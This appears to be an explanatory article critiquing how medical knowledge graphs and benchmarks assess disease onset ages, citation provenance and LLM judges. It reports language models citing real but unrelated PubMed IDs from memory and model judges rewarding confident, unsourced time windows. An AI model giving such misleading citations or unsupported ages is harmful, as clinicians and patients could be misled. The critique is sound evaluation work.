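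HEG-TKG gives its range for Gowers' sign, 3 to 5 years, a "gold" label, the highest of its three grades. A gold statement comes from a curated source, such as GeneReviews or a care guideline, or matches one. ChronoMedKG does not yet draw on GeneReviews, so the label favours HEG-TKG's range. This support is limited, though, because HEG-TKG groups statements by disease, relation and symptom, so a match could confirm that boys with Duchenne develop the sign without confirming when.

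For loss of walking, Monarch Initiative's *Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* describes boys with the classic form as dependent on a wheelchair by their early teens. Both graphs are compatible with that description, so it can't show which is more accurate. A registry could settle the ages for both milestones if it enrolled boys before they reached either one and examined them at regular intervals. It would also have to record treatment, because corticosteroids delay the loss of walking and neither graph's range shows whether the boys had taken them.

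### What each score rewards

The most common scores reward different kinds of answers. An answer passes the containment test only if its whole range lies inside the reference range. A looser test requires only that the two ranges overlap. The table compares six answers with a reference range of 1 to 5 years.

| Answer | Contained in the reference | Overlaps the reference | Overlap divided by union |
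|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 3–4 | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| 2–6 | no | yes | 0.6 |
| 0–18 | no | yes | 0.22 |
| 6–8 | no | no | 0 |
| 40–60 | no | no | 0 |

The containment test favours narrow guesses. It passes "3 to 4", which leaves out at least half of the reference range, but fails the more informative "2 to 6" by a year. The overlap test favours vague answers, and "0 to 18" would pass for nearly every childhood disease. Dividing the overlap by the union penalises both faults, but it gives 0 to the near miss "6 to 8" as well as to the absurd "40 to 60".

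The interval score, introduced earlier for 90% ranges, avoids these problems by using patients' actual ages instead of a reference range. Suppose a model gives a range from l to u that should contain a share 1 − α of patients. For a patient whose true age at the event is x, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the nearest end of the range)

where the distance is 0 if x lies inside the range. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year outside the range costs 10 points.

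| Age at which the boy stops walking | Score for "9–11" | Score for "8–13" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 | 5 |
| 13 | 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 | 5 |

The narrow range scores three points better when it contains a patient's onset age, but does worse by far more than that when it doesn't. The average score over many patients shows which range describes the disease better. A fair test needs individual onset ages, from a registry or Phenopackets, and the model's output must specify what share of patients its range should cover. Both are often missing.

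### How ChronoMedKG compares with Orphadata

ChronoMedKG appeared in May 2026. The software that built it first gathered each disease's names, genes and known symptoms from standard vocabularies, then collected about 2.5 million documents, nearly all of them abstracts. Two language models, DeepSeek V3 and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-nano, read each document separately and extracted statements, with any ages or stages and a supporting quotation. If one of them found nothing, Claude 3 Haiku read the document too. The software kept a statement only if at least two models had extracted it from the same document. It also removed impossible ages.

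Of 13 million extracted statements, 460,497 were kept, and 24.5% of these have an onset age. Requiring two models to agree removes many errors, but the published matching rule compares only the disease, the relation and the symptom. If two models agreed that a disease causes seizures but disagreed about when they start, the database would still keep one model's age. Only 1.6% of the kept statements draw on more than one paper, so most of the onset ages are not supported by a second group of patients.

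Ahmed and colleagues then compared the ChronoMedKG graph with three references. For each disease, they took the median of the graph's ranges for individual symptoms and checked whether it lay inside the reference range. "Strict precision" is the share of diseases that passed this check. "Effective accuracy" also counts mismatches that they considered defensible.

| Reference | Strict precision | Effective accuracy | Diseases compared |
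|---|---|---|---|
| GeneReviews | 56.9% | 86.2% | 116 |
| Orphadata | 50.1% | 92.7% | 2,563 |
| HPOA | 18.6% | 92.6% | 365 |

The gap between the two measures is so large that the result depends mainly on which mismatches count as errors. For Orphadata, the researchers sorted all 2,563 diseases by hand:

| Category | Share | Counted as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Range lies inside the reference range | 50.1% | no |
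| Range differs by one life stage | 15.6% | no |
| Graph dates several symptoms, reference dates the disease | 13.8% | no |
| Range is wider than the reference but overlaps it | 6.7% | no |
| One stray statement distorts the range | 5.7% | no |
| No overlap, and a gap of more than 10 years | 7.3% | yes |

Some of this leniency is reasonable. A range that misses a category's boundary by a few months is hardly a mistake, but it would count as one under containment. However, a ten-year threshold is far too loose for diseases of early life. If a disease begins in the first month and the graph gives 5 to 8 years, the gap is under ten years, so the mismatch can't count as an error, even though a family would consider it one.

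The 13.8% of diseases with several dated symptoms should be counted separately, because comparing them with Orphadata doesn't test the graph's ages. In the paper's example, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the graph's ages run from 2 to 18 because they include heart disease. That range is consistent with Orphadata, but Orphadata can't confirm it. Counting these diseases as successes inflates the result.

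Taking the median across symptoms is also a problem, because a disease begins with its earliest symptom. For Duchenne, ChronoMedKG lists delayed walking at 2 to 5 years, Gowers' sign at 5 to 8, loss of walking at 8 to 12, heart disease at 10 to 18 and breathing problems at 12 to 20. The median is 8 for the lower ages and 12 for the upper ages. Yet the paper gives the graph's median range for Duchenne as 2 to 5 and counts the disease as a match, so the calculation must have used other statements or another method.

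A likely reason for the low strict score against HPOA is that HPO's early categories are narrow. Infantile onset, for example, runs from 28 days to 1 year, and few ranges in whole years could fit inside that. The paper attributes the low score to the breadth of HPO's categories, but ranges fit more easily inside broad categories.

The categories in the table add up to 99.2%. The paper attributes the missing 0.8% to rounding, but rounding six figures to one decimal place can account for at most 0.3 points. This leaves a small gap of about a dozen diseases or more. The five accepted categories add up to 91.9% instead of 92.7%. Either figure is best understood as the share of diseases without a gross conflict, not the share for which the graph gives the right onset age.

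### The audit of 100 diseases and "elderly onset"

ChronoMedKG has onset data for 6,250 diseases that HPOA, Orphadata and Phenopackets don't cover. With no reference data to compare against, Ahmed and colleagues sampled 100 of these diseases, took one statement for each, and asked three models (DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) whether the quotation supported the age range.

A majority of the models rated 76 statements as fully supported, 4 as partially supported, 11 as unsupported and 3 as unverifiable. The models split three ways on the other 6. The paper excludes the 9 unverifiable or split statements and reports full or partial support for 80 of the remaining 91, or 87.9%. Out of all 100 statements, the figure is 80%.

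The sample was also favourable. For each disease, the researchers chose the statement with the most informative timing phrase, so the typical statement probably has weaker support. Two of the three judges were models the researchers had also used to build the graph. In a separate test on diseases where the researchers knew whether the graph was right, DeepSeek V3 alone approved 77.1% of the correct entries and 46.8% of the wrong ones. A panel of three should do better, but nobody has tested this panel on known errors.

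In all 11 unsupported statements, the extraction model had copied a phrase such as "elderly onset" or "mid-trimester" into the record and left the numeric fields empty. The researchers propose a fallback that uses a fixed table to convert these phrases into ages. This would fix 10 of the 11 and raise the score from 80 to 90 out of 91, or 98.9%, without adding any evidence about patients.

Converting a phrase to an age can create false precision, depending on what the record keeps. The audit's conversion table starts older adulthood at 65, while HPO's late onset starts after 60. If "elderly onset" becomes "65 and over", a reader may conclude that nobody in the study fell ill at 62, although the paper may never have given an age. The table also gives all prenatal onset an age of 0 to 0 years, so "mid-trimester" becomes a number that looks exact but no longer shows that onset was in the middle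 of pregnancy.

The harm grows when others reuse the numbers. If a graph and a reference database both convert "childhood" to ages 1 to 11, they may match only because they share a conversion table. Someone calculating a median onset age could also mix ages converted from words with ages that doctors recorded.

Some researchers don't convert imprecise age descriptions to numbers. *Early Manifestations, Diagnostic Pathways, and Epilepsy in Juvenile-Onset Huntington Disease*, a review of published cases, kept these descriptions as words and calculated delays to diagnosis only for patients whose ages at onset and diagnosis were each given as a single number. This loses data, which matters when there are few patients. A database can keep more by storing the original phrase with the converted range, the definition used, and a marker showing that the range was converted. ChronoMedKG already has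 a field for the phrase. If it also marked converted ranges, they would be useful for searching, and anyone calculating ages could leave them out.

### What ChronoTQA measures

The same researchers built ChronoTQA, a set of 3,341 questions about disease timing, with some "static" questions for comparison that ask whether a drug treats a disease or a gene is linked to it. In 2026, they tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3, Gemini and Claude on a sample of 120 questions, using the public chat websites and giving the models no documents. The paper does not name the versions of Gemini and Claude. On average, the models scored 30.1 percentage points lower on the timing questions than on the static ones.

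| Task | Mean score of the four models |
|---|---|
| Which of two diseases begins earlier | 98% |
| Whether an age lies in a disease's onset window | 71% |
| Which disease fits an onset age | 62% |
| At what age a symptom appears, in the model's own words | 4.5% |
| Drug and disease (static) | 85% |
| Gene and disease (static) | 81% |

The 30-point gap comes mostly from one row, the free-text questions. Without them, the timing tasks average 77% and the static tasks 83%, a gap of 6 points. The samples were also very small. The published percentages are consistent with about 17 free-text questions and 9 static ones per model, so each static question was worth about 11 points.

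Some of the easier questions also need little knowledge of timing because a model could answer them from the disease names. One asks whether Maffucci syndrome or congenital hydrocephalus begins earlier, and "congenital" means present at birth. Another asks which of four diseases has prenatal onset, and one option is "isolated congenital microcephaly". Even without such clues, guessing gets about half of the two-way comparisons right.

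### Why the same models scored both 0% and 77%

The 4.5% average on free-text questions suggests that models know almost nothing about onset ages. Another experiment in the same paper suggests the reverse. The researchers gave all 147 questions of this type to three models, again without documents, and the models got 76% to 86% right. Two models took part in both experiments:

| Model | Free-text questions in web chat | All 147 questions, "calibrated" scoring |
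|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested by that name | 76.2% |

Chance can't explain the difference. If GPT-4o-mini normally gets 77% of these questions right, the probability that it would miss all of about 17 randomly chosen ones is less than one in a billion.

The appendices point to the scoring. In the web-chat test, a free-text answer was correct only if its text contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. The other experiment used what the paper calls a calibrated rubric, which allows a margin around the reference range. The margin is half the width of that range, but at least six months and at most two years. ("Calibrated" here describes adjusted scoring rules. It has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

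For the question of when proptosis (bulging eyes) usually appears in Chitayat syndrome, the reference answer is "0.0–2.7 years". The answer "from birth to about age 3" gives nearly the same range, but the strict rule marks it wrong because neither text contains the other. Under the rubric, the margin is half of 2.7, or 1.35 years. If the scorer adds this margin to the upper end, any answer that overlaps roughly the first four years can pass, including "3 to 4 years", which is entirely outside the reference range.

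The strict rule therefore tests whether a model can reproduce a string of characters, while the rubric tests whether the age it gives is in roughly the right part of life. The rubric checks that words such as "childhood" are not too broad, but the paper describes no such check for numeric ranges, so a range as wide as "0 to 18 years" might pass. An earlier version of the scorer had two bugs that inflated accuracy by about 24%, another sign of how much these results depend on the scoring rules.

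The paper draws incompatible conclusions from the two experiments. It concludes from the low score in the web-chat test that models can't produce calibrated age windows from parametric memory, but it attributes the high scores in the other experiment to memory, because the Phenopackets data have been public since 2019 and were probably in the training text. If that is true, the models had the same training to draw on in the web-chat test. Differences in the prompts or the chat websites may have played some part, and rescoring the saved web-chat answers under the rubric would show how much. Until someone does that, neither result is a good estimate of what these models have learned about onset ages.

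The reference ages are also weak. The range for Chitayat syndrome comes from two cases, and by the earlier small-sample formula, the next patient has a 67% chance of falling outside it. Scoring against this range could penalise a model that correctly gives a wider one, and would reward a model that had memorised the two case reports.

### Whether retrieval improved the answers

The researchers repeated the 147 questions with retrieval, giving the three models records from one of three databases. Their main result is that ChronoMedKG's records corrected 47% to 65% of the answers a model had got wrong without retrieval, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 29% for HPOA's.

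That measure leaves out the answers that retrieval made worse. The paper's accuracy figures make it possible to work out how many there were across the three models, which gave 441 answers under each condition:

| Records given to the models | Wrong answers corrected (of 89) | Right answers spoiled (of 352) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.8% |
| PrimeKG | 40 | 51 | 77.3% |
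| HPOA | 20 | 19 | 80.1% |
| ChronoMedKG | 50 | 40 | 82.1% |

ChronoMedKG's records corrected 50 wrong answers and made 40 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 10, or 2.3 percentage points. DeepSeek V3, which scored highest without the records, did slightly worse with them. The reference answers may explain some of the 40 losses, since a model can lose the point by switching from a reference range based on two cases to a better one.

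PrimeKG contains no onset ages, yet adding its records to the prompt corrected 40 of the 89 wrong answers, twice as many as adding HPOA's, so something other than timing data must have caused those corrections. The extra text may have given the model cues about the kind of disease, or the answer may have changed just because the prompt did. Some of ChronoMedKG's 50 corrections probably have the same causes. The researchers could test for these causes by asking the questions a second time without any records, and by giving the models ChronoMedKG's records with the ages removed.

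DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku are also several generations old as of late 2026, and no comparable test of newer models on onset ages appears to have been published. Retrieval might help newer models less because they can recall more without it, or help them more because they use documents better.

The experiment could cover only diseases with published case data. For the 6,250 diseases where ChronoMedKG alone has an onset age, there is no reference data to score an answer against, and readers can check an age only by reading the paper it came from.

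## Tracing a time window to a source that supports it

A citation next to a time window only shows where to look. To find out whether the source supports the window, a reader has to ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does the cited record exist?
2. Is it about this disease?
3. Does its text entail the window, meaning that the window follows from what the text states?
4. Is the study good enough for the claim?

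Suppose a model gives the onset of a rare disease as 14 to 31 months and adds a PMID. A reader who looks up the number might find any of the following:

| What the PMID leads to | Exists? | Right disease? | Entails the window? | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | – | – | – |
| A study of knee surgery | yes | no | – | – |
| A report on the disease that gives 14 and 31 months as ages at diagnosis | yes | yes | no | – |
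| A report on three children that gives the onset as 14 to 31 months | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A study of 60 unrelated patients, found by newborn screening, nearly all with a first symptom between those ages | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The report on three children fails because the next patient has a 50% chance of falling outside their range, as calculated earlier.

Each question takes more work to answer than the one before. Software can look up a PMID in seconds, and the paper's title usually names the disease. Checking whether the paper supports the time window requires reading the relevant passage. Judging the study requires finding out how many patients it covered, how doctors found them and how long they were followed.

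A time window can fail one of these checks and still be true. Ahmed and colleagues describe an example in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, their April 2026 study of citations. GPT-4.1 correctly wrote that Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, reaches its worst point within two to four weeks. But the PMID it gave was for a review of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP), a related disease that develops over eight weeks or more.

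### PMIDs from parametric memory

Ahmed and colleagues wrote 36 patient scenarios about three pairs of diseases that doctors can confuse: Guillain–Barré syndrome and CIDP, Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, and myasthenia gravis and Lambert–Eaton syndrome, which both disrupt signals from nerves to muscles. Fifteen required a diagnosis, nine required a treatment plan, and twelve were about the course of the disease.

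Four models first answered without being asked for citations, and none gave a relevant PMID, which is not very surprising. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave no PMIDs, and GPT-4.1 gave two, both for unrelated papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references in a format like "Wolfe et al., 2016", a name and year that match more than 600 PubMed results.

The researchers then told three models to cite a PMID for every clinical claim:

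| Model | Different PMIDs cited | Relevant | Real paper in an unrelated field | No such record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

More than 90% of these PMIDs exist, so only checking that they exist catches very few of the bad ones. PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so an invented number in the right range usually belongs to some paper. A doctor who looks one up will find a real publication and may not notice that it is about a different topic.

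Even the 15.3% probably overstates how many citations support their claims. Software counted a paper as relevant if its title or index terms contained a listed word, such as "corticosteroid" or "cardiomyopathy", and nobody compared the paper with the claim it was cited for. A paper on corticosteroids for asthma could therefore pass, although a relevant paper with an unusual title could also fail.

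The results apply to models citing from memory, all of which are several releases old as of late 2026. Systems that search while they work are much better at finding real references. Ahmed and colleagues describe an evaluation of one such system, DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2026. Ten rare-disease specialists reviewed its references in 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average. The errors included web addresses that didn't exist and papers about diseases that DeepRare had wrongly diagnosed.

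### How HEG-TKG attaches a source to a claim

The evidence in the HEG-TKG graph is collected before anyone asks a question. The lead author first extracted facts from GeneReviews, OMIM, Orphanet and care guidelines. Two language models then extracted statements about the six diseases from about 2,000 PubMed abstracts, with a supporting quotation of at least three words for each statement. Software converted phrases about time into ages or durations and merged duplicate statements. The finished graph has 6,316 statements, 1,280 of them dated.

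When a question comes in, software selects the relevant statements and gives them to GPT-4.1 with their PMIDs. The prompt tells GPT-4.1 to keep those PMIDs in its answer, along with a label for the evidence tier:

| Tier | Rule | Assigned confidence | Share of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | comes from a curated source or matches one | 0.95 | 4% |
| Silver | two models extracted it, or two papers contain it | 0.85 | 10% |
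| Bronze | one model extracted it from one paper | 0.70 | 86% |

The researchers set the confidence values by rule, so the 0.95 for gold statements is not a measured accuracy rate. The tiers are also a poor guide to study quality. A statement from a report on three children becomes silver if two models extract it, while a finding from a large registry stays bronze if only one does. The paper nevertheless translates silver into "moderate" and bronze into "low" on GRADE, a standard scale that rates the certainty of medical evidence based on the studies themselves.

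The published algorithm also discards any statement extracted from the literature that conflicts with a curated fact. It could therefore reject an age from a new study of treated patients in favor of an older figure from a guideline.

The 203 PMIDs in the graph-based answers all led to real papers on neuromuscular disease. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 ordinary text passages from overlapping sources, and it cited no PMIDs. They conclude that traceable answers require a graph, not just access to documents.

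The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the passages came without PMIDs for GPT-4.1 to copy. The prompt for the text passages also only asked the model to name its sources where possible, with phrases such as "per GeneReviews". A fair comparison would print the PMID beside each passage and ask the model to keep it.

### The audit of 200 claims

Ahmed and colleagues also checked entailment, which many citation studies leave out. They sampled 200 claims from the graph-based answers, with at most five per PMID. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the abstract of the cited paper and chose "entails" if the abstract stated or implied the claim, "contradicts" if it refuted the claim, or "neutral" if it did neither.

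| Tier shown in the answer | Claims | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Silver | 77 | 28 | 47 | 2 |
| Bronze | 116 | 78 | 38 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 106 (53%) | 92 (46%) | 2 (1%) |

The study's summary reports "99% claim-support agreement", which counts every neutral claim as a success. The full papers probably support some of these claims. Five of the seven gold claims cite a Duchenne care guideline whose abstract lists its topics but gives few clinical details. Other neutral claims cite the wrong source. A neurologist had separately objected to two of the cited papers, including one on myasthenia gravis attached to a claim about Guillain–Barré syndrome. The audit labelled all seven claims citing these two papers as neutral.

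The myasthenia paper also passed the relevance check, because it accepted any paper on the neuromuscular diseases in the study. Some PMIDs could therefore point to papers on the wrong disease, even though 100% were reported to be in the right field.

Ahmed and colleagues compare their 1% with published rates of 18% to 50% for fabricated citations and unsupported claims in other AI-written medical text. But the 1% counts only contradictions. The closest equivalent to the published rates is the 47% of claims that the abstract did not entail, which is near the top of that range. This figure would fall if someone repeated the audit with full papers, and it would be more convincing with a different judge, because GPT-4.1 wrote the answers it checked.

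The best-known result of this kind comes from SourceCheckup, an automated audit that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Ahmed and colleagues report that 50% to 90% of models' responses in the audit lacked support from the sources they cited. This range is a share of whole responses, while the 47% is a share of single claims, so comparing them doesn't show which system cites better.

The HEG-TKG audit has no separate result for claims about timing. Ages might be harder to support than other facts because abstracts often include a symptom but not when it begins.

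### "100% verifiable" and 37% cited

Only 37% of the claims in the graph-based answers have a PMID beside them. The share was highest for treatment plans (58%) and lowest for disease trajectories (19%). In two of the six trajectory scenarios, no claims had a PMID to audit, because GPT-4.1's answers included a statement that the graph lacked evidence and relied on expert consensus instead. That was reasonable, but it gave the reader no sources for the timeline.

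Ahmed and colleagues still describe the answers as 100% verifiable, because the system stores a list of all the evidence it gave GPT-4.1 for each one. They report an average of 181 statements, although their total of 26,139 for 36 scenarios works out at 726. To check an uncited age, a doctor would have to search this list for a matching statement.

A time window might have no source that supports it. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to add its own clinical knowledge where the graph had gaps, and to introduce it with the word "Clinically". The graph contained 60% of the features on their checklist, while the answers covered 72%. According to the supplement, the model can supply missing features from parametric memory, and a claim that comes from there has no source in the list, even if the list is complete.

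A test with planted errors supports the same conclusion. The researchers added 15 false statements to the evidence, such as swapped antibodies and reversed ages at which boys with Duchenne and Becker lose the ability to walk. GPT-4.1 still gave the correct information in 12 cases, mixed true and false information in one, and repeated the error in two. Both repeated errors concerned treatment, including a claim that corticosteroids, which are standard care for Duchenne, are harmful to these patients.

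The researchers present the 80% resistance as a safety feature, which it probably is for these diseases. But GPT-4.1 resisted by not using the evidence it was given, so the system's answers don't always reflect the graph. Resistance also depends on the model having learned the right answer in training. For a disease with three published patients, it may have no learned age to compare with a false one. If a disease's treatment has changed, the model could also reject a correct new age in favour of an old one.

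According to the paper, a reader could detect all 15 errors by tracing the citation. The test included no readers, so it is unknown how many doctors would have noticed the errors.

The study's main score, the "Provenance Gap", has a different problem. For each answer it is

gap = coverage − (share of claims with a PMID × citation reliability)

where coverage is the share of checklist features in the answer, and any result below 0 counts as 0. Lower is better. The average was 0.37 with the graph and 0.74 without it. However, an answer can lower its gap by covering less. One graph-based answer covered 38% of the features and cited PMIDs for 45% of its claims. With the reliability of 0.97 that the researchers assigned to the graph, its gap is 0.38 − 0.45 × 0.97, which is below 0 and so counts as perfect. A blank page would also score 0.

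### 577 dated claims and none

To measure how specific the answers were about time, the researchers used software to count dated claims. It found 577 in the 36 graph-based answers and none in the 36 from plain GPT-4.1, meaning GPT-4.1 without any documents. (Claude Opus 4.6 also happened to cite 577 PMIDs, but the two figures are unrelated.)

Three neurologists also rated the answers for temporal precision from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant no information about time, 3 meant vague or inconsistent timelines, and 5 meant explicit time windows with citations.

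| Rater | Plain GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 3.78 | 4.17 |
| First-year trainee | 3.64 | 3.81 |
| Neuromuscular specialist (Guillain–Barré and CIDP only) | 3.83 | 4.40 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. All three raters co-authored the study and could have recognised the graph-based answers by their PMIDs and tier labels, so any bias probably favoured the graph. If the plain answers had contained no dates, scores of 3.6 to 3.8 would be very generous.

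The software more likely missed dates that the neurologists could see. It searched for age ranges and for durations in a computer format, in which "P3Y" means three years. The graph supplies times in that format, so GPT-4.1 may have copied it when given the graph, but had no reason to use it without the graph. The search may have missed phrases such as "by age 12", "in the early teens" or "within four weeks". The paper also calls the 577 claims "PMID-anchored". If the count required a PMID, plain GPT-4.1 would have scored zero regardless of how many ages it gave.

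The software that checked for clinical features had a similar problem. When the researchers reviewed the features it had marked as missing, they found that the answers discussed 70% of them in different words.

Some plain answers probably lacked ages. The paper quotes one on Duchenne that lists delayed milestones and Gowers' sign without any. But for the trajectory scenarios, the researchers prompted for a "detailed disease progression timeline", and it seems unlikely that all six timelines lacked dates. The researchers have published all the answers, and until someone recounts them by hand, the zero is poor evidence that models leave out ages unless prompted for them.

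The neurologists' ratings of verifiability are more convincing. All three rated the graph-based answers higher, by 0.67 to 1.65 points, and each difference was statistically significant. The ratings confirm that PMIDs make an answer easier to check, but they don't show whether the cited papers support it.

### Why model judges missed the absence of citations

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers because neurologists have little time to do it. Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku to rate the verifiability of 108 answers written by GPT-4.1. In a second round, they gave the three models a report on which of the cited PMIDs existed and were relevant.

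| Answers by GPT-4.1 | Mean score without the report | Mean score with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| With text passages | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| With the graph | 4.59 | 4.65 |

In the first round, the judges gave high scores to answers with almost no PMIDs. Claude 3 Haiku gave every plain answer 5 out of 5. The instructions required a score of 1 for answers without citations, so the judges didn't need PubMed to get this right. They apparently rewarded text that sounded like a well-referenced consultation. Their agreement score was −0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

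In the second round, agreement rose to 0.89, which mainly shows that the judges could follow an instruction. The researchers attribute the rise to the report alone, but they had also changed the prompt to tell the judges that verifiability "should be LOW (1-2)" if the report showed no PMIDs or mostly irrelevant ones, and high if most were real and relevant.

The paper describes this experiment as the first demonstration that model judges can't detect fabricated citations. But the judges never received the hundreds of irrelevant PMIDs from Claude and DeepSeek, and the GPT-4.1 answers they received contained hardly any. The experiment shows that three older models, chosen for speed and low cost, overlooked missing citations. Newer judges may do better, but the study didn't test them.

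Judges do better when they can read the source. Ahmed and colleagues mention VeriFact, which compares AI-written text with a patient's health records and agreed with clinicians 92.7% of the time. Their own audit of 200 claims worked in a similar way and raised doubts about the same two papers as the neurologist did. A judge checking a time window therefore needs the passage that supposedly contains the ages, not just a PMID.

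Scores for temporal precision can do more harm. The judges were instructed to give 5 for "precise temporal anchoring" and 1 for vague language, with no check on whether the times were right. In the second round, plain GPT-4.1 averaged 4.89 for its trajectories, even though the judges had just read that none of its claims had a source they could verify.

Suppose two models describe a disease for which nobody has published an age at onset. One output gives the onset of symptoms as "between 18 and 30 months", while the other gives it as childhood and notes that no study reports exact ages. The invented range would score higher under the instructions. A developer who used these scores to choose or train a model would be rewarding unsupported windows. A better rule would give credit for precision only after the window has passed the checks on its source.

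### Checking quotations word for word

The Monarch Initiative's disease database, DisMech, has stricter citation rules. According to the Initiative's *About DisMech*, every claim must have a reference and an exact quotation, which software compares with the source. The database's paper, *DisMech pathograph resource*, lists invented identifiers and "confidently stated unsupported claims" among the problems the project addresses.

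LinkML's *How It Works* describes the comparison. The software retrieves the cited record, which for most PMIDs is only the abstract. It converts the quotation and the source to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and ignores notes in square brackets. It then searches the source for the quotation as an unbroken string of characters. It doesn't use a language model, so the same input always gives the same result.

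The check catches paraphrases presented as quotations, invented citations and PMIDs that lead to unrelated papers. If a quotation fails, the Monarch Initiative tells curators to correct it or remove the evidence. A genuine quotation can still fail if only the abstract was available to check. LinkML's *Content Types* explains that the error message includes a note when this happens, and suggests looking for the full text.

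Exact matching sounds foolproof, but the documented rules leave some gaps for ages:

| Source text | Quotation in the database | Why it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Onset was at 14 years of age." | "4 years of age" | The characters appear inside "14 years of age" |
| "Symptoms began in infancy. Diagnosis was made at 4 years." | "Symptoms began ... at 4 years" | The software checks the text on each side of the dots separately |
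| "Onset was at 1-4 years." | "Onset was at 1.4 years" | Both become "1 4 years" if the software treats a decimal point like a hyphen |

These examples are constructed, and there is no evidence that such errors are common in DisMech. A minimum length for quotations would stop the first error, but that setting is off by default. Curators could prevent all three by quoting the full sentence that contains the age and checking the numbers separately.

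An exact match between a quote and its source doesn't show that the quote supports the claim. According to LinkML's documentation, the tool checks whether the text exists, not whether the claim is true. An agent could accurately quote "the median age at diagnosis was 4 years" and attach it to a claim about age at onset.

DisMech therefore adds a label and a short explanation to each quotation. For example, the Monarch Initiative entry on Noonan syndrome 11 marks quotations from two mouse studies as indirect evidence and explains that the mice had variants in other genes. AI agents write most of this material, including the explanations. Humans review changes before they enter the database, but according to the Monarch Initiative, they don't re-derive every assertion line by line, so some labels may not have been closely checked by a person.

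The quotation mainly helps readers, who can often tell from it within seconds whether the age refers to onset or diagnosis. With only a PMID, they would have to find the paper and search it for the age. HEG-TKG also stores a quotation for each extracted statement, so its answers could show the quotation beside the PMID.

### Whether the study is good enough

None of these tools can determine whether a study is good enough to support a claim, which depends on both the study and the claim. The entry on Noonan syndrome 11 quotes a report on an adult with mild, late-onset thickening of the heart muscle. The report concludes that severe heart disease beginning early in life is not inevitable in people with variants in the associated gene. One exception is enough to support that conclusion, but one patient is not enough to establish the age range in which heart disease usually begins.

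To judge an onset window, a reader needs to know at least how many unrelated patients it is based on and whether ascertainment bias, treatment or censoring could have affected the ages at onset. Software can extract the number of patients from many abstracts. The other details are often only in the full paper, and someone who knows the disease has to decide whether they matter.

US regulators also want clinicians to be able to judge the evidence. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One of the four conditions is that professionals can independently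 review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and methods, identifiable sources, and a notice when patient information is missing. In one of its examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs also summarizes the strength of each study, including the number of patients. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because users are unlikely to have time for a review. The guidance is not binding and doesn't require PMIDs, and software that fails the condition counts as a device rather than being banned, so Ahmed and colleagues overstate the guidance when they write that it mandates independent verification. The exemption also doesn't cover software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers.

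## From a typical disease course to one patient's prognosis

Even a well-sourced time window can be a poor forecast for one person. Suppose a sound study of several hundred patients finds a median survival of 12 months after diagnosis. The median alone doesn't show how widely survival varied.

### What a median of 12 months means for one person

The simplest way to fill in the rest of the curve is to assume constant risk. This means that a patient who is alive today has the same chance of dying in the next month, however long they have already survived. If the median is m months, the share of patients still alive after t months is

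share alive = 0.5^(t/m)

With a median of 12 months, the risk of dying in any one month is 5.6%. Half of the patients are alive after 12 months, a quarter after 24 and an eighth after 36. Rearranging the formula gives the time at which the share alive falls to any chosen level:

| Share who have died | Share still alive | Time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.0 |
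| 75% | 25% | 24.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 39.9 |

A tenth of patients die within about 2 months, the middle half die between about 5 and 24 months, and a tenth live past 40 months. Only 6% die between 11 and 13 months, so a patient who plans for 12 months will almost always be wrong by more than a month. A few long survivors raise the mean to 17.3 months, so "average survival" could refer to either the mean or the 12-month median.

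Patients often mistake median survival for the longest they can live. But if the median is 12 months and the risk of death stays constant, a patient still alive at 12 months has a median of another 12 months ahead.

### Best-case, typical and worst-case ranges

These numbers are similar to those from a real group of patients. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) followed 102 people with incurable cancer who had just been referred to oncologists in Sydney. Their median survival was 12 months, and their survival curve was close to the constant-risk curve. The researchers had not expected such a good fit, since the patients had many different cancers.

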